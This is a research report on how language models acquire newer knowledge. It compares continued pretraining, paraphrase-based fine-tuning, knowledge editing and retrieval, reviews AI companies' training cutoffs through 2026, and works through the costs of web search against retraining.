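Continued pretraining on recent text does little damage to an existing model, but in recent tests the model failed to learn most of the new facts. Fine-tuning works much better on a small set of facts if software first rewrites each one many times and generates questions about it. For simple questions about a new fact, giving the model the text that contains the fact along with the question has usually worked better than either method.

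### Continued pretraining on newer web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued the pretraining of six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Two were OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, three were Llama models from Meta, and one was a Gemma 3 model from Google. They trained each model on pages crawled between its cutoff and June 2025, taken from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that software has filtered for educational value. One version of this text had 6 billion tokens from the highest-rated pages, and another had 40 billion tokens from pages that met a slightly lower standard. The smaller version is about 0.04% the size of the 15-trillion-token dataset on which Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

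The test was Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true/false and four-option questions that software writes from each day's news. The researchers split its questions at each model's cutoff and scored the answers by *macro-F1*. For each possible answer, such as "true" or option B, F1 is:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For each possible answer, TP is the number of questions where the model correctly gave that answer, FP is the number where it gave that answer incorrectly, and FN is the number where that answer was correct but the model didn't give it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all possible answers. A model that answered "true" to every question in a balanced true/false set would be right 50% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.33 because its F1 for "false" would be zero.

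On events after the cutoff, continued pretraining raised macro-F1 by 0.043 on average. The researchers tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) for each model and reported the best result, which probably overstates the gains slightly. They also compared each model's answers to each question before and after training. In the table, which covers only events after the cutoff, a gained answer was wrong before training and right afterwards, and a lost answer was the reverse.

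| Model | Change in macro-F1 | True/false: gained | True/false: lost | Four options: gained | Four options: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.09 | 25.3% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.07 | 20.6% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | 21.5% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.04 | 18.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.02 | 16.0% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
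| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Across all training runs, the models lost about 0.6 right answers for each one they gained. Many of these changes are probably flipped guesses rather than learning or forgetting. When a model gives "true" and "false" similar probabilities, any small change to its weights can flip its answer, which would explain why the true/false columns show so many more changes in both directions.

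General ability hardly changed. On 13 standard tests of reasoning, reading and school knowledge, every model's average stayed within 0.01 of its starting point. The clearest loss was on a test of common sense, where the OLMo models fell about six points. Scores on news from before the cutoff rose by 0.027 on average. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the training text, because a new web crawl mostly revisits old addresses and so repeats much of what the models had already learned. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes mixing old text with new as a standard way to prevent forgetting.

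Repeated updates did no cumulative harm to Llama 3.2 3B. After three rounds of training, each on six months of newer text, its score on news from the first half of 2025 had risen from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as after one large round (0.591). Its score on news from before 2024 stayed at about 0.54.

### Why most of the new facts stay unlearned

After training, OLMo 2 7B correctly answered 53% of the four-option questions about events after its original cutoff, up from 50%. Some of those answers were guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. By this estimate, k rose from about 33% to 37%, so the model was still guessing on more than 60% of the questions. Before the training it couldn't have remembered the events, so most of the original 33% probably comes from ruling out implausible options.

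Even the measured gain comes only partly from new facts. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last training text, so no model could have read about the events. Scores on these questions still rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the gain on the main test. The newer training text may have given the models a better idea of what was going on in the world, or made them better at this kind of question. The remaining 0.015 of the main-test gain is about as large as the difference between two training runs of the same model.

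Training on an article once taught the models little about its details. The models gained about as much on questions the researchers wrote from articles in the training text as they did on the Daily Oracle questions, many of whose answers may not have been in that text. Only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the smaller training set, which consisted of educational pages, not news. Training Gemma 3 1B on each article seven times didn't help much either, and the larger set of 40 billion tokens helped only one of the three models trained on it.

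The models that learned the most tended to have had the least original training for their size, though with only six models this could be chance. A possible explanation is that heavily trained models already make strong predictions that a few new pages cannot shift. None of the models had more than 8 billion weights, and larger ones may need fewer mentions of a fact to remember it.

### Old and new versions of a fact compete

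When a fact changes, the new version has to become more probable than the old one, which the model may have seen thousands of times. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measured how much training this takes. They pretrained small models, with 110 to 682 million weights, on the biographies of invented people whose jobs changed over the years. They then corrected one fact at a time, for example changing a man's employer from Google to PepsiCo, by training repeatedly on a sentence that stated the new fact. They stopped once the model gave the new employer a higher probability than the old one. A simple formula predicted the number of steps well:

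N ≈ D / (η · A · g)

D is the natural logarithm of the old answer's probability minus the natural logarithm of the new answer's probability, both measured before the update. η is the learning rate, g is the size of the first correction computed in training, and A is a constant fitted to the data. If a model gives the old answer, Google, a probability of 90% and the new answer, PepsiCo, 0.1%, D is 6.8. If PepsiCo started at 9%, D would be 2.3, and the update would take about a third as many steps if nothing else differed.

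At 110 million weights, models trained on the biographies in random order needed 88 steps to overwrite a fact and 59 to learn a fact about a new person. Models trained in date order needed 51 and 37. Their corrections were larger, which more than made up for a wider starting gap. Across all sizes, date order reduced the number of steps by 27% to 58%, but those models also did badly on questions about earlier years. Developers generally mix text from many years during pretraining, which is closer to random order. Either way, a single news report provides far fewer repetitions than these small models needed.

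Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, tested the same competition on real models with invented news. They chose 1,000 well-known people, companies and other subjects, and made up a change to one fact about each. They wrote five articles about each change and mixed them with real articles on the same subjects, for a total of about 56 million tokens. They then continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on this text and tested them with four-option questions in which one option was the old fact.

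After ordinary continued pretraining, Llama chose the new fact 6% of the time and the old one 84% of the time. The best method for Llama raised the rate for the new fact to 45%, but the model still chose the old fact as often as the new one. This method placed some of the model's own earlier text about the subject before each article during training, so that the model learned the new fact alongside what it had already learned.

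Models that had learned a fact in one form also often failed to use it in another. A model might learn that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia and still suggest H&M to someone shopping in Moscow. Li and Goyal wrote 60 questions of this kind, using only changes that the models had answered correctly in the four-option test. The trained models' answers reflected the new fact 0.3% to 3% of the time and the old one 78% to 85%. With retrieval, only 17% of answers reflected the new fact, because the questions never mentioned the subject that had changed. When the researchers supplied the right passages, 70% did. Phukan and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial models with live search, which often recommended people who had recently died.

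### Rewriting each fact many times

If repetition in the same words doesn't teach a fact well, varied repetition might. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, took 128 Japanese entertainment news articles from after Llama 3.1 8B's cutoff and had a language model write 200 paraphrases and 50 question-and-answer pairs for each one. Training then had three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on the paraphrases.
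2. Fine-tuning on the questions and answers.
3. *Preference training*, in which the model learns to favour the correct answer over the one it had just given itself.

The model's answers to one question, about three songs by Fujii Kaze that had topped a chart in Thailand, show the effect of each stage. After the first stage, the model named the right songs but gave made-up chart positions for them in the United States, Britain and France. After the second, it gave the right positions but added a made-up claim that one song had been number one for six weeks. After the third, it gave only the correct answer.

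Before any training, the model answered 2% of questions about the articles correctly. Repeating the three stages with new paraphrases and questions raised this to 68%, and using 500 questions per article raised it to 82%. Fine-tuning on the questions alone never raised the score above 26%. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which fine-tuning on questions about recent news taught models little. Each score is based on 100 test questions. The same software wrote the test and training questions from the same articles, so people's own questions would probably be harder.

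The method's drawback is the amount of text it requires. At this rate, a developer teaching a model 1,000 news articles a day would have to generate 200,000 paraphrases and 500,000 question pairs for every round of training. The model also got slightly worse at other things. Its score on a general test of Japanese conversation fell from 4.42 to 4.21 after two rounds and to 3.81 after seven, a drop Yamamoto and Kawahara consider minimal.

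Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used a similar method on invented events set in the 2030s, such as typhoons, elections and a World Cup. To teach 542 facts, they generated 210 articles and about 28,000 training examples, roughly 50 per fact. They also trained the models to say they didn't know about things no article had covered. They compared the results with those of the same models when software put the facts into the prompt.

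Models given the facts in the prompt did better than models trained on them when a question asked for one fact directly, answering 91% correctly. Most of the trained models' disadvantage came from exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. The trained models did better on questions about an event's likely consequences, such as its effect on the economy. They scored more than 50 percentage points higher than the models with the facts in the prompt, which were right only 33% of the time.

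The second result needs some caution because the models with the facts in the prompt declined to answer 44% of the consequence questions, while training had taught the other models to answer questions of this type. A stronger model, or an instruction to make an informed guess, might close much of the gap. Adding ten retrieved facts to the trained models' prompts removed their weakness on numbers, and this combination did best overall.

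Scores fell as the number of new facts grew from 20 to 1,536, but they fell more slowly for the trained models. Training on only the new events also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of academic knowledge by four points. Mixing in an equal number of general examples recovered most of that loss.

### Changing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing, which changes single facts directly in the weights, avoids most of this training. ROME, a well-known method, changes one layer of the model. Such edits are quick, but Zheng and colleagues note that they can have unintended side effects and work poorly for large numbers of facts.

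One difficulty is that facts depend on each other. When a singer releases an album, the number of albums she has made also goes up, but editing the first fact may leave the second unchanged. Another is that an edit can change facts that should stay as they were. When Zheng and colleagues used their own training method on 100 altered facts, the model correctly answered 76% of new questions about the consequences of the changes, but its accuracy on questions about similar subjects that hadn't changed fell from 54% to 10%. Adding examples of unchanged facts to the training brought that accuracy back to 52%.

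These tests may make editing look worse than it would be in practice, because they usually alter facts that rarely change. For example, an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania contradicts much of what the model has learned about European football. Real updates mostly concern details such as officeholders and prices, where fewer other facts conflict with the new one.

### Training and retrieval on the same questions

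*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared retraining with search using 14 years of dated news articles. The researchers tested a model with 448 million weights, trained on news up to the end of 2019, on questions about 2020. Adding the new articles to its search index quickly improved its answers, but a model that had also been retrained on 2020's news did better with the same index. Training helped most with names that appear often in the news, where a search returns many similar articles and can easily pick the wrong one. Retrieval helped most with rare names, which models recall poorly from their weights. Fine-tuning on each month's news took 95% fewer steps than retraining from scratch.

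*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared training with retrieval on larger models, with 7 billion weights. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about American events from August to November 2023. The models either trained on the articles or received relevant passages from them with each question. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on more than 10,000 questions that required combining several facts about events of 2024. Li and Goyal also tested retrieval, and the table includes their results on questions that did not offer the old fact as an option.

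| Study | Model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Best training method | Text supplied with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 48% | 50% | 59% (ten paraphrases of each text) | 88% |
| Li and Goyal | Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 42% | 61% (the model's own text placed before each article) | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 81% (fine-tuning on questions) | 65% |

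Supplying the text beat continued pretraining by 33 to 51 points. In all three studies, the retrieval software searched the same collection the researchers had used to write the questions, and in Li and Goyal's study the query included the answer options. A live search has to find the right page among millions, many of them out of date, so its lead over training would be smaller. But training also had an unusual advantage, because every model's training text was sure to contain the answers.

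Fine-tuning beat retrieval only in the study by Yang and colleagues, and that result may not mean the models learned more facts. A model can learn a question writer's habits, such as making the right option the most detailed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both used the same passages and format. The same kind of fine-tuning also raised scores on older science questions from 34–46% to 78–87%, although those questions did not depend on recent events. Yang and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning can mix up learning facts with learning the pattern of a task.

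Training can come close to retrieval when the collection is small and the generated text is good. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes EntiGraph, a method that generates varied text about a small collection of documents. Continued pretraining on that text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy without access to the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the gain from retrieval. Combining training with retrieval worked better than retrieval alone. But in Ovadia and colleagues' test, adding training to retrieval lowered Mistral's score from 88% to at most 83%. Their training text was much less varied, so it probably taught the model little while still disturbing its other abilities.

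### What trained-in knowledge still offers

A model can use a fact stored in its weights immediately, without searching the web or relying on a page that a publisher might block, but its answer comes with no source. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its origin, so users can't easily check it and developers can't easily correct it.

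Newer weights should also improve searches, because the model's queries would reflect fewer outdated assumptions. None of the studies in this section measured queries, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

Stored knowledge also helps a model judge the text it is given, as Lai and Huang found when they gave models false passages. A model trained on a few months of news about American pressure on Venezuela would also be less likely to dismiss reports of the capture of Venezuela's president as impossible. Öncel and colleagues measured a gain on events later than any of their training text, which suggests that training on recent text helps in this way even when the text doesn't include the event.

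Continued pretraining may teach this kind of background better than it teaches details. Li and Goyal's trained models scored 66% to 69% on questions about the causes and effects of a change, but 53% to 64% on questions about names, dates and other details. Zheng and colleagues' models did worst on exact numbers. Background may also need little training, since the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked closely made nearly all their gains in the first third of the run.

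## Has search led AI companies to refresh training data less often?

Published training cutoffs give little sign that search has led AI companies to refresh training data less often. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their cutoffs forward more often in 2026 than in 2025, although their main models could search the web in both years. Google kept one cutoff for 16 months, which fits the idea better, but its explanation for the slow progress of its largest models does not involve search.

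### Release dates and cutoffs

The gap in the table is the time from a model's stated cutoff to its release. Where a developer gives only a month, the gap starts on the last day of that month. For Claude models, the table uses the reliable cutoff date rather than the later training-data date.

Most of the dates up to June 2026 come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a guide based on the developers' documentation where possible. Google's developer notes list its releases since November 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give the release and cutoff dates for those models. *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the release date of GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives that of GPT-6.2 Astra. The cutoff for GPT-6.2 Astra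 comes from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 1 June 2024 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | 6.1 |
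| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | January 2025 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | May 2025 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | May 2025 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | January 2026 | 2.5 |
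| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | January 2025 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | January 2025 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | January 2025 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | January 2025 (reported) | 15.5 |
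| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | March 2026 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | March 2026 in some domains, January 2025 in others | 4.4 or 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | the same two dates | 5.1 or 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | not given in the release notes | |
| **Models with published weights** | | | |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 20 April 2026 | April 2025 (reported) | 11.7 |
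| MiniMax M3 | 1 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4.0 |

OpenAI's gap was more than ten months for most of 2025 and has been between three and just over six months since December of that year. The company moved its cutoff forward four times in 2026, counting GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff is 16 February 2026. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released about eight and a half months apart, and the cutoff advanced by about the same amount, so the gap was six months at both releases.

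AI companies don't update the training cutoff with every release. GPT-5.4 had the same cutoff as GPT-5.2, and Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2 the same one as Fable 5.1. Cheaper models can go much longer without an update. When Fable 5.1 came out in September with a June 2026 cutoff, Anthropic's smallest current model, Haiku 4.5, still had a cutoff of February 2025. The cheapest model's knowledge was therefore more than a year older than the most expensive one's, and its users depended more on search. By October, according to Anthropic, all four models in its line-up had a cutoff of June 2026.

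Cutoff dates for models with published weights are less reliable. Moonshot doesn't publish a list of cutoffs, and the date for Kimi K2.6 comes from reviewers who repeated the company's specifications. The guide lists cutoffs of September, June and January 2025 for MiniMax's M2, M2.1 and M2.5, which were released in that order. A cutoff is unlikely to move backwards twice, so at least one of those dates is probably wrong. The instructions for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models give their cutoff as "2026", although one snapshot dates from 15 February 2026. Its newest training data may be from 2026, but most of it is probably older.

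### Google's 16 months on one cutoff

Google moved its cutoff forward by seven months in each of two successive generations, from November 2023 for Gemini 1.5 to June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3 Pro began a new generation but kept the January 2025 cutoff, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*. The *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* guide found the same date for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's documentation and rejected blog posts that gave January 2026. Google did not release a model with a newer cutoff until Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026.

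The guide infers that Google expects people to use its search tool, "not fresher weights", for anything after January 2025. The inference is reasonable because Google owns the largest search engine and can connect any Gemini model to it, so old weights should be less of a problem for Google than for a company that has to buy search results.

*谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports Google's explanation for never releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had announced for June. At a conference in September 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company had stepped back from the model and turned to the smaller Flash models because the most important thing at the time was to learn as fast as possible. A company can improve a small model several times while it prepares one large model.

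This explains why Google had no new large model between February and October 2026, which Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, calls "a long gap at the top". It doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro's data was already ten months old at release, or why the Flash models released before July also had the old cutoff. Google may have built all of them on text it had collected for Gemini 2.5 and improved them through better post-training, which doesn't need recent news, but the published dates can't confirm this.

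### Newer data in only some domains

The freeze ended only partially. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card (a summary that a developer publishes with a model), gives the cutoff as March 2026 without qualification. The company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published a month later, gives the same date but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash repeats the warning.

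Google built each of these models on the one before it, going back to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has a reported cutoff of January 2025. For training data, the 3.7 card refers to the 3.6 card, which refers to the 3.5 card. The warning therefore probably applies to Gemini 3.6 Flash as well, even though its card omits it. The simplest reading is that Google took weights that already held knowledge up to January 2025 and trained them further on newer text about certain subjects. The cards don't name the subjects, but they describe improvements mainly in coding and office work, so the newer text may include new software documentation.

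Öncel and colleagues found that such training did little harm to a model's general ability, but it makes the cutoff a poor guide for users. When Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, it was about four months out of date on one subject and more than 18 months out of date on another. This unevenness could also affect whether a model searches. If the harness gives a cutoff of March 2026, a model asked about an event from the autumn of 2025 may answer from memory, although it learned nothing about that subject after January 2025.

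A company can also give a model a few important facts without training it. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026, so it could not have learned this in training. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a passage from the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Opus 5. The passage includes the dates, an explanation that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and an instruction not to deny that the suspension happened. A notice like this works immediately and doesn't depend on the model choosing to search. But it takes up space in every conversation, so a company can add a handful of facts this way but not a year of news.

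### How old a model's knowledge is while people use it

The gap at release understates how old a model's knowledge is in use, because it keeps ageing until a newer model takes over. If people use a model equally on every day until then, the average age of its knowledge is:

A = G + R / 2

G is the age of the model's knowledge at release, and R is the time until its replacement comes out, both in months. The knowledge ages steadily from G months on the first day to G + R months on the last, so its average age is the midpoint, G + R/2.

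Claude Fable 5's knowledge was 4.2 months old at release, and Fable 5.1 replaced the model 2.8 months later. Over that period, the average age of its knowledge was 4.2 + 1.4 = 5.6 months. Excluding the 19 days when nobody could use the model raises the average to 5.9 months, because those days came early, when its knowledge was freshest.

| Model | Replaced by | Gap at release | Months until replacement | Average age in months |
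|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | 12.6 | 7.8 | 16.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the freshest knowledge of any model here when it came out, but it stayed Google's top model for almost eight months, so on average its knowledge was about as old as Fable 5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with old data and also stayed Google's top model for a long time, so its knowledge was more than 20 months old by the time Gemini 4 Argon replaced it.

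Many people also keep using a model after its successor appears, often because they have built software around it. Anthropic won't retire Fable 5 before June 2027, when its knowledge will be 16 months old. In September 2026 Google limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users but said it would keep serving them until further notice. The true averages are therefore higher than those in the table.

More frequent releases would reduce R but not G, so the average age could not fall below the gap. A company with a gap of 2.1 months, the shortest of any 2026 release in the first table, would reach an average age of 2.6 months with monthly releases and 2.2 months with weekly ones. To reach an average of one month with monthly releases, it would need a gap of about two weeks, in which it would have to finish collecting text, train the model, test it and release it.

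Recent releases suggest that the final steps alone can take longer than that. On 23 September, Kavukcuoglu said Gemini 4 was in early post-training, with safety tests under way. Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners a week later and to everyone on 13 October, 20 days after his remarks. OpenAI also first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations.

A company can shorten the gap between collecting some of its data and releasing a model by adding newer text late in training. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data within about five weeks of the model's release. Even then, a model learns the most recent months poorly, and no training schedule helps it answer questions about events from the same day.

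### The reasons companies give for new models

The companies sell new models mainly on ability and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. According to Rojas, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also charges a fifth less per token for the newer model. Its launch post for GPT-6 Astra highlights computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) presents that model as one for the hardest problems.

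Anthropic gives newer knowledge little attention in its releases. The cutoff moved forward by five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's overview of the new model describes improvements in coding, research and office documents, and leaves the cutoff to the specifications. Fable 5.2 did not have a newer cutoff, so fresher knowledge cannot have been the main purpose of that release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* instead emphasizes coding, science, finance and a lower price.

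Marketing is weak evidence of motive, though. A company might want newer data but advertise a coding score because it thinks that sells better. Newer data also helps with coding, because a model trained on this year's software documentation writes better code. Another likely reason to begin a new training run is more computing power, which lets a company train a larger model or train for longer. There is little public information about this. The model cards for the Gemini Flash models, for example, don't give the amount of computing used.

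A company has to choose which text to use for any new pretraining run, and including a recent crawl adds little to the expense. Fresher knowledge may therefore often be a by-product of a run that the company wanted for other reasons. That would explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's cutoffs advanced quickly in 2026, when they were releasing stronger models every few months, and why Google's did not change while it concentrated on improving models it already had.

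### Is search a cause?

Search could still have made the companies less hurried to refresh their training data. Without it, a general assistant whose knowledge was 20 months old would have been hard to sell, so search probably made Google's long freeze easier to tolerate, though this doesn't show that search caused the freeze.

The comparison between companies counts against search as the main cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all added it to their products by mid-2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search among the model's tools, as Google's page for Gemini 3 Pro does, yet only one of the two companies refreshed its data. Search can't explain that difference by itself, because both models had it. Google also still had its search tool in July 2026, when the cutoff moved again.

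Models without built-in search don't have consistently fresher data either. The *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* guide lists Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 as able to use tools that a developer supplies, and Kimi K2.6 as having no browsing of its own. The gap was about 12 months for Kimi K2.6 and 4 months for MiniMax M3. If search let companies put off refreshing, Moonshot, which develops Kimi, would have had more reason than OpenAI to refresh its data. But Moonshot may have had less money for new training runs, and the companies differ in many other ways that make them hard to compare.

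A better test would compare the same company's plans with and without search. Microsoft's closure of its Bing interface in August 2025 came close to such an experiment, because it cut off a supply of search results for some developers but not others. If search is a substitute for retraining, the developers who lost this supply should have refreshed their models sooner. To check this, researchers would need to know which developers relied on Bing and when each had planned its next run. They can't tell from public cutoffs and release dates whether a company delayed a run because search was good enough or because it was short of chips.

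## What does an up-to-date answer cost by search and by training?

Training is a fixed cost that a company pays in advance, while search costs money each time a model uses it. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many people ask about the new facts before those facts go out of date.

### The price of one search

Developers who build on a commercial model pay a search fee plus the normal token price for the text the model then reads. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches. Google gives developers 5,000 free searches a month and then charges $14 per 1,000. A single request to Gemini can trigger several searches, and Google charges for each one.

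The amount of text a search returns varies. For two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 input tokens per search. The table uses 8,000 tokens per search for every model and list prices from October and November 2026.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Search fee | Reading 8,000 tokens | Total | Fee as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.010 | $0.0008 | $0.011 | 93% |
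| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.014 | $0.0024 | $0.016 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.014 | $0.006 | $0.020 | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.010 | $0.016 | $0.026 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.010 | $0.032 | $0.042 | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.010 | $0.064 | $0.074 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.010 | $0.080 | $0.090 | 11% |

Google's price list doesn't make clear whether search result text counts as input, so the table counts it as input. The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 uses its lowest rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash's price per token will double on 1 January 2027, which would raise its total to 2.6 cents.

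With Haiku 5.5, the search fee is more than 12 times the cost of reading the results, but with Fable 5.1, reading costs eight times as much as the fee. A developer using an expensive model can therefore save money by fetching less text, while one using a cheap model can save only by searching less.

### Why long searches cost so much more

A model processes its entire context window again at each step, so fetched text adds to the bill more than once. Anthropic counts search results as input at every later step of a turn and in later turns of the conversation.

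Answering the invented question about the Port Ellery mayoral election took two searches, 27,370 input tokens and 420 output tokens. With GPT-6.2 Sol, that costs 7.9 cents, including 2 cents in search fees. OpenAI charges a twentieth of Sol's normal price for text stored from an earlier step, although storing the text costs a quarter more than reading it once. If the software stored everything, the same answer would cost about 5 cents.

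For longer research the rereading dominates. If each of n searches adds r tokens and the model reads the whole window after each one, the total is:

tokens read = r · n(n + 1) / 2

If a model runs thirty searches that each return 8,000 tokens, and rereads all the earlier results after each search, it processes 3.7 million tokens. That costs $7.44 at Sol's price, plus 30 cents in search fees. Caching the earlier results lowers the total to about $1.25.

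The other way to save money is to return less text per search. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a harness that finds relevant passages of up to 1,024 tokens but gives the model only the best-matching snippet from each, roughly a tenth of the passage. Ten snippets take about 1,000 tokens. If each search returned that much and the text were stored, the 30-search question would cost about 42 cents, including 30 cents in search fees.

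The harness gave more accurate answers than two other open harnesses with each of three models on each of three benchmarks, so the shorter text did not reduce accuracy in those tests. The model could retrieve more of a passage when a snippet was too short, which adds some tokens back. The tests used fixed collections of documents, where nothing goes out of date.

### The wait

Search also takes time. Claude pauses its answer during each search, then processes the results before continuing. The model ran five times to answer the Port Ellery question, whereas an answer from stored knowledge takes one run.

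OpenAI recommends its quick mode for simple lookups because a model that plans its own searches takes longer. Developers can remove the limit on how much text a search returns, but OpenAI warns that this increases delay and cost. A few seconds may matter more than 2.6 cents to someone waiting on a spoken reply, but they hardly matter for a report that runs in the background.

### Have search fees fallen with token prices?

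Search fees have fallen much less than token prices. Anthropic launched its search tool in May 2025 at $10 per 1,000 searches (Dataconomy, 2025) and still charges that, while the input price of its small model fell from $1 per million tokens for Haiku 4.5 to $0.10 for Haiku 5.5. That 90% cut reduced the cost of a search with 8,000 tokens of results, including the fee, by only 40%, from 1.8 cents to 1.1 cents.

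Google has cut both its search fee and its free allowance. The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing* reported a launch price of $35 per 1,000 searches, two and a half times today's price. In *Grounding free quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer quotes a Google employee who had said about a year earlier that charges began after 1,500 searches a day. Making 1,500 searches a day would have been free then but would now cost about $560 a month.

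One likely reason for the difference is that better chips and smaller models make tokens cheaper but do less to reduce the cost of crawling the web and keeping an index up to date. Few companies sell search over most of the web, so competition may also be weaker. None of them publishes what a search costs to run.

### When a refresh pays for itself

Suppose a company spends R dollars on training newer facts into a model. Without the new training, the model would search on some questions that it can now answer from memory. Call the share of all questions spared a search s, and the cost of each spared search c. After N questions the company has saved N · s · c, so the refresh has paid for itself when:

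N = R / (s · c)

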